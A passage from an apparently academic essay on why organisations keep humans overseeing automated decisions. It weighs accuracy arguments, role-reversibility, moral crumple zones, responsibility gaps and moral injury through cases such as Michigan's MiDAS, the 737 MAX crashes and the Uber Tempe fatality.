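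For roles that people do not choose, such as being a daughter or a citizen, Hardimon also asks whether, on reflection, people ought to occupy them. The same test is useful for the overseer's role, even though people do choose it. A person could reasonably accept a duty to answer for decisions if she has the time to examine them, the information to question them and the right to refuse them. There seems little reason for anyone to accept that duty when decisions made on a hospital's behalf pass her every few seconds and the hospital will not let her slow them down.

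## The view that the human is a means to better decisions

Some writers think the human role is valuable only if it leads to better decisions, since the people a decision affects mostly want it to be correct. On this view, a hospital that cannot give its overseers the time and standing to answer for decisions could stop expecting them to do so, and keep them only if they improve its decisions.

*The right to human decision* lists Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the many governments that endorse giving a person the final say over important automated decisions. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds this puzzling because lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, yet she sees significant evidence that automation works well in such fields, including health care, transport and workplace safety.

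### Soldiers as they are

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethics module for weapons, applies the view to killing in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he expects robots to behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About one in ten reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not say they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

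Arkin gives several reasons to expect a robot to make better decisions than a soldier. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can let it wait. It can carry sensors that see through walls, and it feels neither fear nor anger. It also need not fit new information to an existing belief, as people tend to do, a habit that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin suggests that if robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them.

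Arkin's prototype had run only in simulation, and he thought the goal attainable "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium in the meantime and wanted the robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow kinds of situation. He also holds that robots have no moral agency and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use, even when the robot, rather than a soldier, decides to fire.

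In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of these weapons compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his emotions in check. In one of their examples, a soldier comes upon children playing with realistic toy guns, reads the fear on their mother's face, understands that it is a game and holds his fire. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently watched a friend die, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. This soldier may well shoot, and Heller points out that people who can make the right judgment do not always make it.

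Heller supports the point with experiments. In one, military cadets had to decide quickly whether men were holding guns or harmless objects. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, trained naval officers judged how threatening approaching aircraft were in six simulated scenarios, and the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees. Heller also doesn't expect compassion to make up for such failings. He cites an estimate that 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification, and compassion does not protect a civilian whom a soldier has mistaken for a fighter.

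Heller argues that an overseer who watches a weapon in real time has the same weaknesses and may also trust the machine too much or too little. He would therefore have people choose a lawful kind of target before the battle and check that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. He calls this "meaningful human certification", a phrase he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. It is a form of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory correction, and its advantage is that it gives people time to think.

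Heller is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers, but it should also be with real machines. He compares tired, frightened people with weapons that he expects to exist eventually, and whoever certifies those weapons can test for the boy with the toy gun only if they foresee him. The number of deaths also depends on more than accuracy. The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that weapons which spare lives make it easier for governments to go to war. If each attack kills half as many civilians but there are three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half.

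### A right to a better decision

Most automated decisions involve paperwork, not weapons, and the American law professor Aziz Huq carefully defends the view for decisions of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he asks whether someone who faces a benefit or a penalty from the state can demand that a person decide. He considers only decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which past data allow good predictions, such as those on welfare and bail. This excludes many of the matters that now go to trial.

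Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision. Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population. The person affected might have an interest in taking part and offering reasons. A machine's way of deciding might be defective in itself, because it gives no reasons or ignores the individual. Or machine decisions might harm society more widely. He concludes that none of these grounds supports a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. (Statisticians call a tool well calibrated if its predictions match events, so that the predicted event occurs in about one in five of the cases it scores at 20 percent.) He thinks this right is usually the best answer to worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

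Like Heller, Huq doubts that the choice is between a human and a machine. People design the machine and decide how to use it, so the dispute is better understood as being about when people should be involved.

Human judgment did worse than automation in one of his examples and better in another. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer. A household whose bad pipe stayed in the ground gained nothing from having a person make the decision. In Arkansas, however, a woman named Catherine Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

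### When a reviewer helps

Stories like these cannot show whether review is worthwhile, because a reviewer who rescues one person may wrong another. Three numbers are needed.

- e is the machine's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- d is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and puts right.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

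With no reviewer, the error rate is e. With one, the errors she misses remain, which come to e × (1 − d), and she adds errors of her own, which come to (1 − e) × f. Errors therefore fall only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong. A human reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors but also overturns 3 percent of the correct decisions. She corrects 120 of the 200 wrong decisions, leaving 80, and overturns 294 of the 9,800 correct ones. There are now 374 wrong decisions, so her review has raised the error rate from 2 percent to 3.74 percent. To avoid raising the error rate, she would have to overturn no more than about 1.2 percent of the correct decisions.

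The better the machine is, the less room she has. The table keeps d at 60 percent.

| Machine's error rate (e) | Highest f at which the reviewer does no net harm |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

The reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of her interventions are right. In the example, she intervenes 414 times and is right 120 times, or 29 percent. A reviewer who sometimes overturns correct decisions will do more harm than good if the machine is accurate enough. If results are all that matter, the hospital should be glad to drop her role once a machine decides better.

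A hospital might do better by sending her only the doubtful cases. Suppose the machine can pick out 500 decisions that contain 100 of its 200 errors. With the same skill, she corrects 60 of those errors and wrongly changes 12 of the 400 correct decisions, so total errors fall from 200 to 152. She helps because the machine's error rate among the cases she sees is now 20 percent.

The formula also treats every error as equally bad, which is seldom true. The original reviewer increases the number of errors, but she still reduces harm if each error she catches would have done more than about two and a half times as much harm as each one she creates. In an emergency department the ratio could be much higher. A missed heart attack can kill, whereas moving someone up unnecessarily may make the people behind him wait a few more minutes each. But somebody has to decide how much extra waiting is justified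 to catch one heart attack, because the formula cannot determine that.

### The Michigan figures

The Michigan unemployment system, MiDAS, appears to show human review working. Crootof and colleagues report errors in 93 percent of its fully automated fraud findings and 44 percent of those that a person had reviewed, but these figures come from different reviews. The 93 percent comes from an early check of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published results for all the findings that claimants had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*). It had reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer began and then referred to an investigator.

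The gap between 85 and 44 percent is still large, but this was not a controlled comparison. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and it re-examined only findings of fraud. The 22,589 cases therefore exclude any accusation that an investigator dropped, rightly or wrongly. The formula requires knowing how many of the machine's errors the investigators caught and how many real frauds they let go, and the figures show neither.

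Having a person involved also did not always mean that someone used independent judgment. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, when MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's record and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within ten days online, or fourteen on paper, was found guilty of intentional fraud by default. Staff could make the determination instead of the computer, but they could use the same "logic trees", the fixed rules that the agency had supplied.

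After a former employer claimed that Patti Jo Cahoo had left her job voluntarily, a human examiner looked at her file and opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, but she had stopped claiming benefits the year before and said she never saw it. A year later the agency found her guilty of fraud because she had not replied, and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. A person who applies the machine's rule in this way is unlikely to catch an error that the rule produces.

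Many of the errors came from the agency's own rule. The agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered 14,454 findings with some staff involvement, 6,872 of which the agency had reversed. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter, so people appeared to have worked in weeks when they had not. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff who used it were following agency policy at the time, and their decisions counted as errors only afterwards.

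Newer systems can put pressure on the reviewer too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool recommend rulings on contested unemployment claims, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and the state would investigate every disagreement. Those investigations could reveal where the tool goes wrong. But the referee would also have a reason to sign that is unrelated to the merits of the claim, because signing would take five minutes and any revision would prompt an investigation.

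### What counts as an error

Michigan also illustrates the main reply to the view that only results matter. In most of the cases that the final review reversed, the claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS could not determine intent, and it treated silence and certain answers on a multiple-choice form as proof of it. The agency in 2015 and the agency in 2017 could have agreed on how much each claimant was overpaid and still disagreed about who had committed fraud.

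The formula works only when people agree on which outputs are wrong, and this agency's staff had not agreed. According to the court, a consulting company, CSG, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. A manager who shared CSG's view would have counted many of their refusals as correct accusations wrongly overturned, and so as part of f. A manager applying the 2017 standard would have counted some of the same refusals as errors caught, and so as part of d.

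Moral decisions often raise this problem. Heller grants that weighing civilian lives against military advantage can require comparing things that have no common measure, and that humans sometimes cannot do this either. He concludes that humans have no special advantage. The same point limits what he can claim for machines, since nobody can show that a machine weighs lives more accurately without an agreed weight to compare its answer with. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly that arguments from human failings overlook the complexity of decisions about people and the special emotional and moral considerations they involve.

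Someone who cares only about results can answer that we should settle the standard first and then measure. Michigan's experience gives this answer some support. The Department of Labor, rather than an individual examiner, ended the averaging of wages there, and the legislature later banned fraud findings based only on a computer-detected discrepancy. When standards are disputed, people need to debate the rules, but they need not take part in every decision. However, rule-makers do not foresee every case. A staff member who knows that a claimant has moved house can see that the claimant's silence does not prove fraud, and may be the first to realise that the rule is bad. Staff can do something about a bad rule only if their job includes questioning rules as well as applying them.

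### Whether the judge could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment even where the standard is clear and the machine meets it better. They accept that people can still catch some disastrous errors that machines miss, but they expect this argument for keeping humans to "wear thin as technology evolves". Their defense rests instead on an idea of democratic equality that they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way.

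Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant, and that people like him could then judge her. A machine cannot be in that position, however good its verdicts are. They say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) maintain that their argument would hold even if machines were superior in every utilitarian sense. They add that being open to the same judgment makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

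In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For instance, the risk of standing trial herself restrains a human judge who might otherwise become careless or cruel. If restraint is the only purpose of role-reversibility, a reliably restrained machine does not need it, and the argument for role-reversibility is about results.

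The dispute depends on whether a defendant would have grounds to complain about judges who were beyond the law but never made a mistake. If the judges were people, many of us would say yes, because citizens who judge and cannot be judged have a higher standing than everyone else. This is harder to say of a machine, which is not a citizen and gains no standing from its exemption. Any inequality is more likely to lie between the people who set the machine's rules and the people who live under them. But an official who approved Michigan's logic trees could lose his job and have to fill in the same questionnaire. That may meet part of the demand for role-reversibility without anyone reviewing individual claims, although the accused would still not face a fellow citizen.

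In the triage nurse's case, those who look only at results are right about the man who died. Nobody disputes that a heart attack should come before a sprained wrist, so his low ranking was an error. If the nurse's changes to the queue did more harm than good overall, the hospital should stop her from making them, or send her only patients whose ranking by the tool is uncertain. It could not justify extra deaths by saying that a person was in charge of the ranking.

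The nurse's critics and defenders have less to measure when the tool has to weigh one kind of suffering against another. For example, it might place a man with a slight risk of something serious ahead of a woman in severe pain who is in no danger. Whoever built the tool has chosen how much pain counts, and a low error rate shows only that the tool applies that choice consistently. The nurse, who sees the woman waiting, has reason to question that choice. She could also be in the woman's place one day, but this supports giving her a say in the rule more than a veto over each ranking. Her claim to decide a particular case is stronger when two patients are equally urgent and only one doctor is free. A coin toss would then produce no more errors than she would, but the patient who has to wait may reasonably prefer that the choice was made by someone who could have been waiting too.

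## The view that the human is there to take the blame

A hospital might also keep the nurse for the less respectable reason that she can take the blame when the triage tool makes a mistake. Even an excellent tool will sometimes put a dying man at the bottom of the queue, and his family, the newspapers and perhaps a court will then want to know whose fault it was. The nurse was watching the screen that evening, so she is the obvious person to blame. Some critics suspect that overseers are often there for this purpose, even when their employers say they are there for safety or judgment.

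A post that exists so that someone can be blamed would last until the machine was perfect. An employer might even value the post more as the machine took over the work, because fewer other people would be close enough to an accident to blame. But taking the blame is something that happens to a person, and it doesn't help any patient. If the critics are right about a post, the person in it carries a moral burden without performing a moral function.

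### The crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), is the best-known statement of this suspicion. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system's reputation by taking the blame for what the system did, despite having had little control over it.

Her main examples are older than today's machine learning. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down after its operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full, and they thought too much water was flowing. The clogged pipe that began the accident had given trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Within two weeks of the meltdown,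 the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed over control, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Elish grants that the pilots had the time and knowledge to recover, but she is more interested in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies the handover itself, even though decades of research show that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute. Once the autopilot has met its standard, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. Elish thinks a crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because the way the system is built helps to settle in advance who will take the blame.

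Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when the system fails. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician who typed commands quickly could set off a software error that made the screen indicate that the machine had delivered no dose, so the technician would deliver another. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and that the technician had almost no way of noticing the fault. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

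Elish writes about how people perceive blame, particularly in America, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She says that a crumple zone may arise by accident. Her evidence therefore supports the claim that operators end up with blame that belongs partly to others. The stronger claim, that organisations keep people in place to take the blame, would need evidence about motives, and she offers little.

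### Three accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a single faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The pilots could pull against it or cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew did not know it existed. The second crew knew about it and cut the power, but then could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. The pilots' control was close to the kind Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) describe in *Strange Loops* when they say that the pilots appeared to be the humans in the loop.

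After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the first crash, found failings by the crew and maintenance staff. It also faulted Boeing for relying on one sensor, for leaving MCAS out of the manual and for its assumptions about how pilots would react. In 2021 American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud its regulator. The only individual they tried was a former Boeing pilot who had dealt with that regulator. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him. The dead pilots took some of the blame at first, but most of it later moved to the company. One reason may be that a second crew had the same fault, which made it harder to believe that the first had simply flown badly.

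The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in August 2017 involved much simpler automation. The ship's touch-screens made it hard to know who was steering, though they made no decisions for the crew. Professional Mariner reports that the ship was in a mode that allowed steering to pass from one station to another unintentionally. The watchkeepers wrongly believed they had lost steering, then ran the throttles at different speeds without meaning to. The destroyer turned sharply into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, and ten sailors died. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, investigators concluded that the watchkeepers could still have avoided the collision half a minute before it happened.

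The ship's commanding officer, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed the crew's confusion, and their failure to warn nearby ships that they thought they had lost steering, as contributing factors. According to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker, the design of the touch-screens made the crew's errors more likely, and the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The Navy later announced that it would put mechanical controls back on its destroyers.

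Elish's account fits the watchkeepers better than it fits Sanchez. The watchkeepers were the nearest operators, and a poor design limited what they could know. Sanchez was the captain, and navies by long tradition hold captains responsible for their ships. A writer on the USNI Blog, which the US Naval Institute publishes, accepts that "Command is Command" but points out that the probable cause starts well beyond the ship. Both can be true, because a captain is still responsible for his own failures if the Navy trained his crew badly, and his guilty plea would leave the Navy's failure unaddressed.

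Elish opens her article with the third accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as safety driver. The software did all the driving, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She could take control at any moment.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver instead. Uber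 had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. However, it also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", in which people pay less attention because a machine usually performs well, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. Uber recorded its drivers on camera but rarely reviewed the footage. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The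 unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he could not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reports that in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television, saying that the show was playing on one phone while she read work messages on another. They told the court that an accident was inevitable with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

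Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition allows for. She could have braked, and the NTSB thinks braking would probably have helped. Since she was not blameless, the complaint on her behalf has to be that she alone faced a criminal charge for a failure that Uber had made likely by taking away the second person and leaving nobody to check on the first.

The official investigators looked beyond the operator in all three cases, so they do not seem to create the crumple zones. They look for every cause that someone could remove, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. The NTSB does not assign fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, so the jury deciding who pays may never see the fullest account of who contributed to an accident. These accidents were also famous, and nobody will spend twenty months investigating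 how an agency trained a benefits clerk when a claimant complains that the clerk approved a wrong accusation generated by a computer.

### Seeming to decide

Before anything goes wrong, the same overseer can give people a false idea of who is making the decisions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues examine this by asking two questions where most writers ask one: whether a person has real influence over particular cases, and whether a person appears to. The answers give four combinations.

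| | A person influences the decision | No person influences it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It looks as though a person does | "Manifest humanity": a doctor diagnoses a patient with the help of a scan | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk delivers a refusal that she cannot change |
| It looks automatic | "Faux automation": workers in Colombia guide a delivery robot in California | "Full automation": a machine draws a lottery |

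A skeuomorph is a feature kept from an older device after it has lost its purpose, like the shutter click on a phone that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think that some clerks have become skeuomorphs. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns away a driver for bringing his proof of insurance on a phone instead of on paper. Because she is human, he supposes that a good argument might persuade her, but she has no authority to make an exception. He will probably direct at her the anger he would otherwise have directed at whoever wrote the rule.

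Such pretence harms the driver, who wastes his effort on someone who cannot help him and may never find the person who could. It also harms public debate, since citizens cannot decide whether to automate a service if they believe that people still run it. But Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do not object to every human role that has no effect on the decision. They mention a hospital patient who learned over a robot's video link that he was dying. His family was outraged, and many people would agree that someone should have been in the room, even though it would not have changed the prognosis. A nurse who explains rankings she cannot change may do similar good, provided the family knows that she cannot change them.

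In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name the use of such people in publicity after greenwashing, in which a company advertises environmental virtues it lacks. A developer or public agency humanwashes a system when it says there is a "human in the loop" to reassure people, without saying what the human does. They note that firms also had a legal reason to claim a human role, because a proposed European directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played one.

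They trace the trouble partly to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". The control systems of early robotics had an actual loop, in which information travelled from sensors to a controller and instructions travelled back to the machine. A system that rejects a loan application usually has no such return path. In ordinary speech, a colleague who is "kept in the loop" receives information and isn't expected to act on it. A hospital that says its nurse is in the loop may mean that she sees the rankings, while patients think it means she decides them.

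Wilson and colleagues recommend asking of any such claim what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. They say that including a person in decisions with no evident effect is likely to be humanwashing. This is a good test for claims about accuracy but too strict for other roles, because the nurse who only explains has no effect on the rankings and may still be doing what the hospital says she does. An organisation deceives people when it lets them believe she can do something she can't. Their paper is a short argument, not a survey, so it doesn't establish how common humanwashing is.

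### When nobody seems to be responsible

Elish's argument assumes that the blame an operator takes belongs to somebody else, but it might belong to nobody. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this possibility in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He argued that when a machine follows instructions someone wrote, its manufacturer or operator can have the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and neither of them can fully predict, even in principle, what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face harms that cannot be attributed to anyone under our usual ways of assigning responsibility.

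Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in "Killer Robots" (2007), which he wrote before his argument about respect. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender, and looked for someone to hold responsible.

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and a system that learns will do things they did not foresee.
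- The officer who launched it did not choose this target. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it seems to blame her for its choice.
- The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nothing we did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

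The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who have suffered a wrong look for someone to punish, and that if no one deserves it they may punish someone who does not. An organisation faced with a gap of this kind may be tempted to appoint an overseer, which can appear to solve the problem because there is always someone to name to the family. But the appointment does not make the machine any more predictable, and if Matthias is right, the overseer is no more responsible than anyone else was.

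Several philosophers doubt that such gaps are common, or that they exist. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the great majority of supposed cases. A negligent person fails to take the care a reasonable person would, and a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Neither has to foresee the particular harm to be at fault. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground cannot predict which child will pick it up, and nobody thinks this excuses him. Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when gaps arise and why they would matter. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates any special gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machines.

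The three accidents support the sceptics' view. Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads and had a driver in the car because it expected the system to fail sometimes, even though it could not have known that the software would misclassify this woman on this evening. Boeing and the Navy had even less excuse, since neither MCAS nor a touch-screen learns. In each case we can name people who could have taken more care, and the difficulty is finding out how much each of them contributed.

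The sceptics have not dealt with the case in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still made a rare, fatal mistake, which by definition is not negligence. One response is to treat the death as a misfortune for which nobody is to blame, as when a patient dies of a rare reaction to a well-tested drug, and to arrange for someone to pay compensation. This seems right for triage, but it is harder to accept in war, where the person killed was someone's target. There, a careless commander may also deserve blame and still escape conviction, because the criminal law requires intent or knowledge.

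### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments on the separate question of how ordinary people assign blame in such cases. Participants read about a hospital where an AI triage tool misclassified a patient, who died a preventable death. They then rated the moral responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

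In the first experiment, with 260 people, the story had three versions: the tool's decisions needed the nurse's authorisation, she could step in when necessary, or the tool ran without her. The first two versions produced very similar ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board. Ratings in the third differed clearly from both, most of all for the nurse. Ratings of the tool were effectively the same throughout. Engineers and lawyers treat the distinction between being in the loop and being on it as important, and moving from approving every ranking to watching the queue would change the nurse's job a great deal, but it made little difference to how people judged her.

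The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the system was designed. In some versions, the tool responded to the reasons that people in the hospital cared about, and someone understood it well enough to answer for it. Other versions did not meet these conditions. Poor design raised the ratings of the IT staff and the board but made no significant difference to the rating of the nurse.

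When the design was at fault, people blamed those at the top more but did not blame the nurse less, so the researchers' statement that design failures "shift" blame up the chain could mislead. This supports half of Elish's argument, that an overseer should expect blame for being close to the accident even if others gave her a bad tool. It does not support the other half, that blaming the operator protects the organisation, because people blamed the board as well. The increases were also modest, with design accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 percent for the board, once other factors were set aside. Participants also read a summary that named all four parties and described what each had done. After a real death, people may hear about the nurse immediately but learn about the board's decisions much later or not at all.

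None of this settles whom we ought to blame. The participants may have been right that the nurse's failure to look is as bad with a poor tool as with a good one. But if the poor tool also kept her from seeing what was wrong, she had less chance to prevent the death, and her rating should have fallen.

### Accepting responsibility with a post

One reply to the critics is that people often agree to answer for things they do not fully control, and we do not usually think they have been wronged. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give her final authority over it. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) gives the example of a Marine commander who trains his troops and sends them out to act on their own, but still answers for what they do, sometimes in law. An overseer might take on responsibility for a machine in the same way.

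The comparison holds only if the overseer's position resembles the commander's in four respects.

- She needs real power over the outcome. The commander can train his Marines, hold them back or relieve one of duty, whereas a clerk who can only read out a refusal has nothing of the kind.
- She needs information, both about the case in front of her and about where the machine tends to fail. The first 737 MAX crew lacked this, because Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.
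- She has to consent, knowing what she is agreeing to. A nurse who agreed to look after patients has not thereby agreed to answer for a tool that the hospital bought later.
- She must have a right to refuse, without losing her job, when the conditions for doing the work properly are missing. A safety driver could then decline to go out without a second person in the car.

Of power, information and consent, consent achieves the least by itself. An employer could pay someone well to take the blame for whatever a machine does, and if she accepted knowing what that meant, we might think the employer had treated her fairly. But the widow of the man with the heart attack would be talking to somebody who had no part in the decision and could tell her nothing about it. Power and information protect the widow as well as the overseer, because without them the overseer's answers to her are worthless.

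Even when all four conditions hold, accepting a post makes a person liable to answer for failures, and perhaps to resign or pay compensation for them, but it does not make her guilty of each one. A captain may rightly lose his command because his ship collided while he was in charge, even if he did everything anyone could ask. Calling him negligent is a further claim about how he behaved.

The triage nurse already has the power to move a patient and some standing to object. If the hospital also showed her why the tool ranked patients as it did, kept the number of patients she reviews manageable, and properly asked whether she would take on the work, it could fairly hold her responsible for the queue. The critics' charge would then no longer apply to her post.

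### A burden without blame

Alexander, a US Navy officer, is concerned with the psychological effects on the person. Clinicians use the term moral injury for the lasting damage people may suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Its signs include guilt, shame and loss of trust, and clinicians distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, in which fear plays a larger part. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury because soldiers would no longer do the killing themselves. Alexander argues that the soldiers who send out such weapons may feel responsible for what the weapons do.

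His best argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse about the death than a bystander did. The philosopher David Sussman adds that the rest of us should excuse the driver, while the driver should resist being excused. Something similar could be true of a soldier whose weapon kills a civilian after everyone has taken proper care, and of a nurse who looked at the man, asked the right questions and reasonably agreed with the tool.

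Alexander also draws on what soldiers say about their machines. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, mourned some that were destroyed and occasionally risked their lives to protect one. He suggests that people who feel this close to a machine may also see its acts as partly their own. This is plausible, but grieving for a robot is different from feeling guilty about what it did.

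Alexander acknowledges that there is no direct evidence, so he relies on studies of drone crews. One found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in their rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder, which suggests that distance did not protect the drone pilots. But the comparison may overstate the distress of someone operating an autonomous weapon, because drone crews take part in every attack, whereas she may learn of one only afterwards. It could also understate her distress. Alexander quotes the researcher Jai Galliott, who thinks that operators may suffer moral injury precisely because the machine has left them unable to act on their own values.

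If Alexander is right, an overseer's feeling of guilt is poor evidence that she was at fault. The nurse may sincerely tell investigators that she should have caught the error, even though nobody with forty patients and a list of ranks could have done so. A hospital that treated this as a confession could avoid asking why she had forty patients. It owes her support and an inquiry that covers its own decisions as well as hers.

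## The view that the moral work belongs to the whole organisation

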